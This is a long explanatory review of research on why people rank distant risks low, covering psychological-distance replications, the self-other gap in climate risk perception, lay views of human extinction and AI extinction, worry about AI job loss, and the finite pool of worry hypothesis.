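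Weak scenarios don't seem to explain the results. Participants from the other experiments rated how distant the scenarios felt, and their ratings differed greatly between the near and far versions (d = 0.98 for time and 1.98 for likelihood). In an earlier check, directly asking people to think more abstractly or more concretely also strongly shifted which descriptions they chose (d = 1.42).

Defenders of the theory dispute how well the project tested it. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the project, criticises it for including participants who were inattentive or not tested in their native language, and for using poor translations and confusing scenarios. It also argues that the distance ratings did not check the scenarios as the experiments used them.

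Inattention probably doesn't explain much. About 17% of participants failed a comprehension check, but the estimate for time stayed at 0.08 without them, though the confidence interval then included zero. Poor translation is harder to rule out, but the results didn't differ detectably between countries or languages.

A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, raises concerns about measurement. Calderon and colleagues accept that the "how" and "why" descriptions cover only part of what the theory means by abstraction. A broader measure could still detect effects that theirs missed.

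The defenders' case is strongest for distance in time. Their commentary reports a reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new experiment, and both found an effect. *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, 2021) also found one. Students spent a minute imagining their lives either tomorrow or in a year, and the researchers excluded anyone who entered the wrong date. Among the remaining 485 students, d was 0.28 (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.46). That interval overlaps with the international project's, so a true effect between 0.10 and 0.16 would fit both. But the paper also lists an unpublished study of 897 people that found an effect of −0.18, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

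The evidence for likelihood as a form of distance is much weaker. This matters especially for AI, because loss of control seems remote mainly in being unlikely. If people give it low priority because it seems unreal, it is more likely because they doubt it will happen than because they picture it too abstractly.

The international project measured abstraction, not concern, so whether distant harms worry people less remains open. Other researchers have reported sizeable effects of distance on judgements and behaviour, and Calderon and colleagues ask how such a small change in abstraction could produce them. Those effects may also be inflated, or distance may act through something other than abstraction. For example, someone who discounts later losses, or who thinks a catastrophe unlikely, could give it low priority however vividly they imagine it.

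## Do people see climate harm as someone else's problem?

On average, people rate their own risk from climate change as lower than other people's. Researchers have found this gap in nearly every group they have studied. The people in these groups aren't necessarily wrong, because many of them live in places that are safer than most. The gap doesn't depend on the disputed idea that people think about distant events more abstractly, since someone can picture a flood in full detail and still expect it to hit another town. Many people think about AI in a similar way, expecting it to take other people's jobs before their own.

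### How large the gap is

Psychologists call the difference between the risk people see for themselves and the risk they see for others a self–other discrepancy. *Meta-analytical evidence of a self–other discrepancy in climate change-related risk perceptions* (Sandlund, Bergquist and colleagues, 2026) combined 83 measurements of it from 60 datasets, covering 70,337 people in 17 countries. The researchers recorded their analysis plan in advance (preregistration), which left them less freedom to pick whichever method gave the most striking result. Because some datasets supplied several measurements, they used a multilevel model, which allows for similarities between results from the same dataset.

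People rated their own risk lower than other people's, with an average gap of d = −0.54 (95% confidence interval −0.68 to −0.39). That is about 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The gap was in this direction in 81 of the 83 measurements. It appeared both for particular kinds of extreme weather and for climate change in general.

Publication bias may still have inflated the average, but it would struggle to produce such a consistent pattern on its own.

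### Where the 65% comes from

The University of Gothenburg described the result differently in its press release, *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others* (2026), which said that 65% of participants rated their own risk as lower than that of others. News outlets repeated the figure, including Euronews in Gilliver's article *Europeans’ ‘psychological bias’ to climate change risks slowing down progress, warns study*.

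The 65% sounds like a count of participants, but it is probably a conversion from d. A standard formula turns d into the probability that a rating picked at random from one set is higher than a rating picked at random from another:

probability = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ is the share of a bell-shaped distribution below a given value. For a gap of 0.54, the formula gives Φ(0.38), or 65%.

On this reading, a randomly chosen rating of "other people's risk" would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of "my own risk" 65% of the time. The two ratings would usually come from different people. Counting how many people rate others' risk above their own would instead mean comparing each person's two ratings, and the same d is compatible with very different counts.

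Suppose 100 people rate the risk to themselves and the risk to other people from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation is 20. If all of them rate their own risk 10.8 points lower, d is −0.54 and the share who rate their own risk lower is 100%. If 27 of them rate their own risk 40 points lower and the other 73 see no difference, the average gap is still 10.8 points and d is still −0.54, but the share is 27%.

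Under another standard conversion, 71% of ratings for other people would lie above the average rating for oneself. The average gap is therefore a safer summary of the evidence than any statement about what most participants did.

### Neighbours, Europeans and farmers

Sandlund and colleagues found that the gap was larger when people compared themselves with their compatriots or humanity as a whole than with specific people such as neighbours. An earlier version of the paper, *Someone Else's Risk*, reports a figure of −0.23 (confidence interval −0.35 to −0.11) for this result. This seems to be the gap with specific people, although the wording could also mean the difference between the two kinds of comparison. On either reading, the gap with specific people is smaller but doesn't disappear.

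Researchers have seen the same pattern with disease. *The Influence of Communication on College Students’ Self–Other Risk Perceptions of COVID-19* cites an experiment by Wu and Lin in which the gap widened when people compared themselves with someone more distant. This fits psychological distance if remote people seem more likely to be victims. At least for the climate, it also fits accurate judgement, because people share the same weather with their neighbours but not with people on another continent.

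The differences between regions are similarly ambiguous. Sandlund and colleagues found the gap in Europe, the United States and Asia, but it was largest among Europeans and smaller in high-risk regions such as parts of Asia. Gilliver contrasts the European result with Europe's rate of warming, about twice the global average, and reports that a single year of extreme weather there cost at least €126 billion and killed thousands of people. But a cool, rich country can warm quickly and still be safer than a hot, poor one, so Europeans who think most of humanity is in more danger than they are may well be right. This reasoning doesn't support a European's claim to be safer than other people in the same country.

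The two measurements that did not fit the pattern came from farmers, one group in China and one in South Korea, who had suffered the effects of climate change directly. Pär Bjälkebring, one of the researchers, says in the university's release that this suggests direct experience reduces the gap. It might, but farmers also depend on the weather for their income, so their risk is probably at least as high as the average person's. Two groups out of 83 are too few to separate the effect of experience from the effect of farming.

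*Experience of extreme weather affects climate change mitigation and adaptation responses* reports that British people affected by floods saw a greater threat from climate change to themselves and their local area than a national sample did. This result is also hard to interpret. The flood may have changed how they felt about the risk, but it may also have taught them something true about where they live, since homes that have flooded once are often in places that will flood again.

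### Can most people be below average?

Magnus Bergquist, another of the researchers, says in the same release that the studies didn't measure people's actual risk, so the team can't tell whether individuals are too optimistic. But the paper's abstract calls the gap "a widespread misperception" that may hinder public engagement. Comparing ratings can't establish that the gap is a misperception, or that closing it would change what people do.

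Whether people are making a mistake depends on the group they belong to and how risk varies within it. Three invented cases show how.

| Who answers | Actual yearly risk of flood damage | Average risk | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people in a safe country, comparing themselves with a world of ten people | 5% for these two, 20% for the other eight | 17% | Both are below average |
| Ten neighbours on a flat street, comparing themselves with one another | 10% for each | 10% | Nobody is below average |
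| Ten neighbours on a hill, comparing themselves with one another | 5% for the eight higher up, 30% for the two at the bottom | 10% | Eight are below average |

A survey conducted only in a safe country would find that everyone believed they were safer than the average person in the world, and they would all be right. A survey that asks Europeans to compare their own risk with humanity's may be close to this case.

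If every resident of the flat street says "6% for me, 10% for the average neighbour", the gap must be an error, because the answers imply that the street's average risk is both 6% and 10%. In this example, the residents are too optimistic about their own homes. But a researcher who didn't know the actual risks couldn't tell whether this was the mistake or whether they were too pessimistic about their neighbours' homes.

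On the hill, a few people carry much of the risk, so eight out of ten residents can correctly say that theirs is below average. Flood risk is often skewed like this. Even if 65% of people really do say their risk is below average, that wouldn't prove that any of them are wrong.

Skewed risk alone doesn't explain an average gap, though. If the ten residents on the hill each state their own risk correctly, their answers average 10%, which is the true average for the street. A d of −0.54 within a single group must therefore come from people's errors, a survey that misses some of those most at risk, or a rating scale that distorts the answers.

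### The case that surveys create the gap

The debate over distorted answers began outside climate research. Psychologists had long found that people rate themselves less likely than average to suffer misfortunes such as heart disease, and took this as proof of unrealistic optimism. Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, argued that unbiased people could produce the same results for purely statistical reasons.

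A common survey question asks people to compare their risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). On the hill, the eight safer residents might each choose −1 and the two at the bottom might each choose +3. The average answer would be −0.2, which looks like optimism even though nobody has misjudged their risk. To balance the others, the two residents at the bottom would need to choose +4, but the scale stops at +3.

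The distortion grows as the risk becomes rarer. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, use the example of lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get. They imagine people who know their own future perfectly. The 6% who will get the disease answer +3 and the other 94% answer −1, so the average is

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76.

For the answers to balance, the future patients would have to choose a number close to +16.

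Small samples worsen the problem, because they are more likely to include too few of the rare high-risk people than too many. If a sample of 100 includes five future patients instead of six, the average falls to −0.80.

A third distortion can arise even when people rate themselves and others separately. People tend to overestimate how common rare events are, partly because a guess about a very small probability has more room to be too high than too low. Suppose 2% of homes flood each year, but a woman who knows her home is on high ground believes the figure is 10%. She might put her own risk at 3%, which is too high but still well below what she believes is average.

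Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for these distortions and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones, which is closer to pessimism. They also point out that rare good events can help distinguish real optimism from a statistical artefact. Optimistic people should think they are more likely than others to experience such events, whereas the statistical account predicts that people will seem pessimistic about them. Some earlier experiments found pessimism about rare good events and optimism about common ones, but the evidence on good events is more limited and more mixed than the evidence on bad ones.

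These distortions probably explain some of the climate gap, but there are reasons to doubt that they explain it all. They should be stronger for a rare event, such as losing a home to a wildfire, than for harm from climate change in general, which nearly half of Americans expect to suffer, but Sandlund and colleagues found a similar gap for both. The distortions also arise only when people know something that sets their own risk apart. A homeowner knows whether her house is on a hill, but she usually has less reason to think that a heatwave will spare her and not the family next door. The gap that remains when people compare themselves with their neighbours is therefore the best evidence of a genuine error. If that gap is −0.23, it is less than half the overall gap.

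### Worse over there

People also tend to think that the environment is in worse condition far away than where they live. The environmental psychologist David Uzzell, who has studied this in several countries, writes in The Psychologist that people see the environment as worse off globally than nationally, and worse off nationally than locally. Students in the UK and Sweden also expected the environment to be significantly worse in 20 years. *Cross-Cultural Evidence for Spatial Bias* compares global and local ratings by 3,277 people from 22 countries and another 1,131 from eight countries, and finds a larger gap among happier and younger people.

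These results are harder to explain by respondents living in safe places, because towns can't all be cleaner than the world average. But "the global environment" also includes oceans, ice sheets and rainforests where few respondents live, so it could be in worse condition than the average town.

If people are making a mistake, it may be about faraway places. Their ratings of their own country's environment agree fairly closely with experts' ratings. But they know other places mostly through the media, as Our World in Data points out, and disasters make the news more often than ordinary weeks do. Someone who has seen Bangladesh only in footage of floods may overestimate the danger to people there while judging her own danger quite well. Correcting her mistake would narrow the gap between the two estimates without making her more worried about herself.

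The pattern extends beyond the environment to Covid-19. Oner, Szpunar and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in 15 countries, who on average expected the pandemic to end sooner, and to infect a smaller share of people, in their own country than in the rest of the world.

People seem to think that the environment is in more trouble far away but that they themselves are in less danger than other people, which doesn't fit the idea that people take distant harm less seriously. Both beliefs could lead someone to tell a pollster that climate change is a serious problem and then vote based on petrol prices.

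### "Me personally" and future generations

Yale and George Mason have surveyed Americans since 2008 on how much they think global warming will harm various groups, including themselves. This is the longest record of how Americans see their own risk. The table gives the share of adults who expected a moderate amount or a great deal of harm. The figures up to May 2017 come from tables that Leiserowitz and colleagues published that year, and the October 2017 figures come from a release carried by YubaNet (2017).

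| Survey | Harm to me personally | Harm to future generations | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 32% | 61% | 29 |
| March 2015 | 36% | 63% | 27 |
| May 2017 | 43% | 71% | 28 |
| October 2017 | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| November 2025 | 44% | 68% | 24 |
| April 2026 | 45% | 68% | 23 |

More Americans now expect global warming to harm them personally than in 2008, though no more than in 2017. Part of the early rise came from a drop in the share who said they didn't know whether it would, from 23% in 2008 to 9% in May 2017. Among those who gave an answer, the share expecting harm to themselves rose from about 42% to 47%, while the share expecting harm to future generations stayed close to 78%.

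Most of the gap between "me" and "future generations" probably reflects a real difference in exposure rather than bias. Temperatures are still rising, so people born in 2060 will live through more warming than today's 60-year-olds. The gap is therefore weak evidence that people distance themselves from the problem.

Comparing people with their compatriots is more revealing. In April 2026, Leiserowitz and colleagues found that 45% expected harm to themselves, 49% to their family, 51% to people in their community and 58% to people in the United States. The sample represented the whole country, so living in a safer place than the average American can't explain the 13-point gap between the first figure and the last. But respondents could expect harm to "people in the United States" without expecting it to reach the average American. Someone in Ohio may expect a hurricane to devastate parts of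 Florida, count that as such harm, and correctly expect to be fine.

In December 2025, YouGov removed some of the ambiguity about time by asking 1,126 adult citizens about the next 50 years. Only 16% expected a large amount of harm to themselves, compared with 21% for their local community, 34% for the United States and 41% for the world. Among adults under 30, 22% expected a large amount of personal harm, compared with 14% of those aged 30 and over. That difference makes sense because many older respondents won't be alive for most of the 50 years.

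In the same poll, 47% thought they would see catastrophic effects of climate change within their lifetime. At least about two-thirds of this group didn't expect a large amount of harm to themselves, even assuming that everyone who did expect it was in the group. These people see climate change as likely and close in time, but they think it will mainly harm others.

People who expect the worst harm to fall on others don't necessarily care less about it. *Cross-cultural evidence for temporal pessimism about climate change harm* draws on answers from 108,946 people, who consistently expected more harm to future generations than to themselves. The difference was larger among people who worried more about the climate. Part of this is arithmetic, since someone who thinks climate change is harmless will expect no harm to either group. But if people placed the harm on others mainly to avoid worrying,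 the difference should be smaller among those who worried more. The difference was also larger in richer countries, as we would expect if people judged the risks accurately and wealth protects those alive today.

American surveys show the same pattern. In April 2026, 66% of adults worried about global warming and 45% expected it to do them at least moderate harm, so at least 21% worried without expecting that much harm to themselves. Expecting personal harm also doesn't seem to be enough to make global warming a priority. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that, in November 2025, 44% of adults expected it to harm them. Only 1% of registered voters put it first that month, so nearly everyone who expected harm put something else first.

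## Why does human extinction, above all from AI, seem remote?

Human extinction would kill everyone, so nobody can expect it to happen only to other people, but it can still seem remote in time or likelihood. When researchers asked Americans for the chance of extinction within a century, however, the median answer was 5%, which is far from negligible, and Americans still ranked preventing it below health care and education. Most people seem to judge extinction by the number of deaths and to think little about the future that would be lost. AI seems more remote than several other possible causes, since few people think of it unprompted. Researchers have suggested psychological reasons for this, but the evidence for them is indirect.

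### How bad would extinction be?

Most people think extinction would be bad, though a sizeable minority don't. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78% of 183 Americans called it bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports two American surveys and one Chinese survey that offered a neutral option. Between 66% and 70% called extinction in the next 100 years bad, 21% to 27% neither good nor bad, and the rest good. If people wouldn't mind extinction, that is enough to explain why they give it low priority, without a theory of psychological distance.

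It is harder to judge how much worse extinction is than other catastrophes. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the wars was bigger, because survivors of the first could rebuild, while extinction would end everything humanity might have gone on to do.

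Schubert and colleagues tested his prediction by asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% to make recovery more plausible. Of 257 British participants, 83% ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. Only 23% of this group thought the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying.

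The majority's answer follows from counting deaths. In a world of eight billion people, the smaller catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion and extinction would kill another 1.6 billion, so the first loss is four times as bad as the second. People would judge the second loss to be worse only if they also counted the future that extinction would prevent.

Other participants saw different versions of the question. The table shows the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

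| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die, and people are unharmed | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that sympathy for the victims draws attention to the immediate deaths. This fits the higher share for zebras, whose deaths presumably upset people less. The British result for sterilisation also fits, but the American increase could be due to chance.

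The reminder about the future had a clearer effect in both countries. In it, the researchers told participants that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, but would have no future after extinction. Most participants must have known this already, so the increase suggests that many people don't think about the distant future unless someone mentions it. But the researchers also used the reminder to ask participants to consider long-term consequences, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

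The version with the much better future is less informative about everyday opinion, because it described a world without war, crime or depression. In the survey of 183 Americans, people on average expected the future to be about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse (a correlation of 0.51).

Even with the reminder, half of the British group thought the first 80% of deaths mattered more. This may be a considered view, since some moral theories hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering it causes, and that nobody loses anything by never being born. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether an additional happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

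People who work to prevent extinction see it differently. The researchers recruited 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. In the basic version, 24 of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected thought the second step was worse. Many of them had probably met Parfit's argument before, so the result doesn't show whether this judgement led them to the cause or they acquired it through their involvement.

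### Eight billion deaths and one million

People's concern usually grows much more slowly than the number of victims. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity and have studied it mainly in charitable giving, where donors may offer little more to help many people than to help one. One remedy is to ask donors what they would give to help one person before asking about the whole group.

Coleman and colleagues adapted this method to extinction in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before reducing the risk became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20% among people who were asked this straight away, and 9.5% among people who first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. The comparison apparently made people take more account of the scale of extinction.

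They were still far from counting every death equally. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. If someone would make the city the top priority only if its destruction were certain, counting deaths equally would mean doing the same for the world at a risk of one in 8,000, or 0.0125%. The median threshold was 9.5%, which is 760 times that. Some of this difference could be reasonable, since a risk to the whole world may be harder to reduce than a risk to one city, and many people are uncomfortable with very small probabilities.

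Lowering the threshold did not detectably change participants' priorities. Participants weighed preventing extinction against five current concerns, such as health care and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current concern) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it (d = 0.07).

A lesson in weighing risks didn't raise priorities either. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of an event by the harm it would do. Both groups then averaged about −0.7 on the same scale. The lesson did lower the median estimate of the chance of extinction, from 12% to 5%. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed and not depend much on the probabilities they state.

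The priorities seem to depend on the survey, though. Without any intervention, participants slightly favoured preventing extinction in the first experiment and slightly favoured current concerns in the second. Preventing extinction did worse than in either experiment in a March 2024 ranking, where 251 Americans placed it sixth of eight issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

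People disagreed sharply about where to rank extinction, which came sixth overall. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.73, larger than the 2.29 expected if people had ranked it at random. Many must therefore have put it near the top or bottom, and fewer in the middle.

Many people also contradict themselves about extinction. In a survey of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But 71% set the level of risk that would justify this priority above their own estimate of the risk, which implies that it shouldn't be the highest priority. At least 34% must have given both answers.

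The median estimate in that survey was 5% and the median threshold was 30%. In a Chinese survey, the medians were 15% and 40%. The American estimate is close to the 6% median that Coleman and colleagues cite from a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk. Most people are not fatalistic either, since 92% of the Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

These estimates are probably fragile. In an earlier study, only 3% of participants put human extinction within 100 years. Both findings could be true, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction this century still expects humanity to survive the century. But some people may say "5%" just to mean "unlikely".

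### Which threats come to mind

AI is rarely among the first causes of human extinction that people think of. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three most likely causes in the next 100 years, without giving them a list to choose from, and 9% named AI.

Polls that offer a list of causes get a different result. In the table, the figures for British people choosing from a list come from a YouGov poll that Elsey and Moss cite, and the American figures come from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 adult citizens. Both polls let respondents choose up to three causes.

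| Cause of extinction | Britain, no list, 2024 | Britain, list, 2023 | United States, list, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% | 34% |
| Nuclear war | 42% | 55% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 37% | 29% | 26% |
| Asteroid or similar | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| AI | 9% | 17% | 16% |

People were less likely to choose climate change, pandemics or asteroids from a list than to write them in, partly because most people chose only about two causes, while nearly everyone filled in all three blanks. They were almost twice as likely to choose AI from the list as to write it in. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once someone mentions it, or may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. People were also more likely to choose nuclear war from the list, but many of those filling in the blanks wrote only "war", which the researchers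 counted separately.

The idea has become more familiar. In 2016, 5% of British people chose robots or AI from the list, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival* (2023). The American figure of 16% may be out of date, because the share of liberals who worry about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

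People can rank a risk low on these lists without thinking it is tiny. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 Americans. Only 4% picked AI as the single most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. But 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, so most of that 22% must have picked something else as the most likely cause.

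The same poll found that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, although YouGov had recently found 46% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. People can evidently tell a pollster they are concerned about something they seldom think about. This lack of daily worry may also help explain why AI extinction so rarely comes to mind.

### Three proposed barriers

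Trippenbach and colleagues propose that warnings about AI extinction fail to mobilise people because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to relate the warnings to. The researchers infer these barriers from other psychological research and don't test them. Extinction was the least persuasive of six themes in their message test, but this kind of test can't show why.

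The argument about death relies on terror management theory, which holds that awareness of death causes deep anxiety, and that people protect themselves from it by defending their self-esteem and the beliefs of their culture. Someone who hears that AI will kill everyone might therefore dismiss the warning, or cling more tightly to the belief that technology brings progress.

Evidence for terror management theory is weaker than it once seemed. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of the theory's key effects, in which reminders of death make people defend their cultural worldview more strongly. People might still avoid conversations about death, as Trippenbach and colleagues say happens in cancer care, without defending their worldview more strongly.

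Avoidance of death also can't easily explain why AI seems more remote than other threats. Nuclear war would kill just as surely, yet Americans choose it most often as a cause of human extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with raising public concern, and report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots. Both the film and the news stories were about death. Other people's deaths, such as these suicides, may be easier to think about than one's own, but the film showed a war that could have killed its viewers.

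Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large something will become when it grows by a constant percentage. People often assume it will keep growing by the same amount as in the first step. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles ten times reaches 1,024, but someone who assumes it grows by 1 each time would expect only 11.

Mistaking exponential growth for linear growth can make a danger seem much further off. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of the tasks it can do doubles every year. After ten years, it can do tasks that take a person 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Someone who expects the length to grow by an hour a year would predict 11 hours after ten years, and would think six-month tasks were more than 1,000 years away.

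Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias makes rapid AI self-improvement seem unrealistic, even to highly educated people who know about the bias. That would matter only if AI does keep improving exponentially, and people may doubt this for reasons unrelated to the bias. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, three times the share who thought extinction within 50 years was at least moderately likely. This suggests that many people already expected very capable AI and mainly doubted that it would kill everyone. However, the question about AI's intelligence set no deadline, so the bias could still have affected how soon they expected such AI.

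The last barrier comes from the self-reference effect: people remember information better when it relates to them. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Most people know the idea only from films such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, and Trippenbach and colleagues think this makes it seem like fiction. They say nuclear war was different in 1983 because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities.

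This fits the surveys better than avoidance of death does, since most people have lived through a pandemic and seen extreme weather. Asteroids are an exception, because Americans choose them more often than AI even though nobody alive has seen a devastating impact. Perhaps a collision is easier to picture, or people know that one helped kill the dinosaurs. The self-reference effect also concerns memory, and people can remember a warning without believing it or acting on it.

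### My job and other people's jobs

AI's effect on work is much closer to people's own experience than extinction is, but even here many seem more worried about others than about themselves. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The figure was 22% in Gallup (2023), which asked about this "happening to you, personally, in the near future".

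Far more people expect job losses in general. In King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a British survey from April 2026, 57% of the public and 54% of workers thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment. Among workers, 69% were worried about the economic impact of the losses.

Comparing American and British answers to different questions can't show precisely how much more people worry about jobs in general than about their own, but surveys that asked the same people about both also found a gap. In the British survey, 55% of workers weren't concerned about AI replacing their own job, according to Newswav's *Majority of UK fears AI will cause widespread unemployment and civil unrest*. In August 2025, YouGov found that 62% of Americans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, while 22% of those with a job worried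 about its effect on their own.

As with flooding, the harm could be widespread and still spare most people. If AI eliminated one job in ten over the next five years and created few new ones, nine workers in ten would keep their jobs. A Gallup survey reported by LatestLY found that in February 2026, 18% of American workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years. If only one in ten lost their jobs, workers as a group would have been too pessimistic about their own prospects.

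As with climate risk, the averages don't show how many people see a threat only to others. In the British survey, as few as 9% of workers may have expected widespread unemployment without being concerned about their own job.

Time may explain some of the gap. YouGov found that 35% of Americans who hadn't retired were worried about AI's effect on their future career, while 22% of employed people were worried about its effect on their current job. The first group also includes students and people out of work, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a worker could easily feel safe this year and doubt that the job will last until retirement.

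Personal experience of AI does seem to go with more worry about work. Using Gallup surveys, Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that American workers who use AI at least several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who use it only a few times a month or year. Using AI may give frequent users the personal reference point that Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction lacks. But they may also have the jobs that AI can most easily take over.

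## What besides distance keeps these risks low on the list?

People can rank a risk low even when it seems close and likely. A new crisis may take their attention, or their party may play the risk down. They may think few others care, or doubt that their government could do anything useful. They may also have weighed the risk against other problems and decided that those should come first. Distance could produce the same low ranking, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where these explanations predict something that distance does not.

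| Explanation | What it predicts that distance does not |
|---|---|
| Competition for attention | A risk falls down the list when another crisis starts, although it is no further away than before |
| Political identity | Parties move apart in their concern about the same risk |
| Misjudging other people | Worried people do more once they learn how many others are worried |
| Distrust and lack of control | Worried people who distrust the government want less action than worried people who trust it |
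| Reasoned judgement | People rank a risk lower if they think effort would do more good elsewhere |

### Competing worries

The "finite pool of worry" is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, traces it to work by Linville and Fischer in 1991 and describes an experiment with Argentine farmers. The farmers faced the same crop decisions twice, the second time with a forecast of bad growing weather, and rated several worries from 0 to 10. With the forecast, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political situation hadn't changed.

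Covid-19 was a much larger test, because it gave people a new danger to worry about without making climate change more distant. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Their ratings of how serious climate change was did not detectably change on three of four measures. On the fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", the average rating fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale (d = 0.09). Three months into lockdown, 55% still thought climate change was a bigger future threat to the world than Covid-19, while 33% thought the opposite. Climate protests and Australian wildfires between the two surveys may have offset some of the pandemic's effect.

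People did talk about the climate much less. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the following six months. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that US Facebook users shared 80% less climate content as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly during the autumn's record wildfires.

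*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about Covid-19, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry less about it. An earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), reports that when a person's worry about Covid-19 rose, their worry about the climate tended to rise too. This may only mean that anxious people worry about everything, but a fixed pool of worry would produce the opposite result.

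Smirnov and Hsieh instead concluded that worry is finite, after finding that climate tweets became less fearful and angry as well as less common, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*. But tweets come only from people who choose to post. If the most alarmed users switched to tweeting about the virus, the remaining climate tweets would be calmer even if nobody's feelings about the climate had changed.

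War doesn't seem to use up a fixed supply of worry either. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about suffering climate-related bad weather within three years, compared with 44% of those whose lives it had changed least. The survey took place only once, so it can't show that the war caused the extra worry.

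Other crises may weaken support for climate policies more easily than worry about climate change, though the experimental results conflict. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite one experiment in which mentioning Covid-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, and another in which the war in Ukraine didn't reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action.

Lack of attention alone could explain why a risk ranks low, at least when pollsters ask people to name the most important problem without offering a list. Leaf Van Boven, a psychologist quoted in University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020), says that even a moment's attention to an environmental risk can make it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. If so, asking people how worried they are about climate change may briefly restore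 the worry being measured. Surveys could then find steady worry throughout a crisis even if people rarely felt it between surveys.

Some critics of warnings about AI extinction similarly expect dramatic future dangers to distract people from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In one experiment, the headlines seemed to lower the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but the next experiment found a small difference in the other direction. Participants saw the headlines only briefly, so the results don't rule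 out a shift in attention over months of news coverage.

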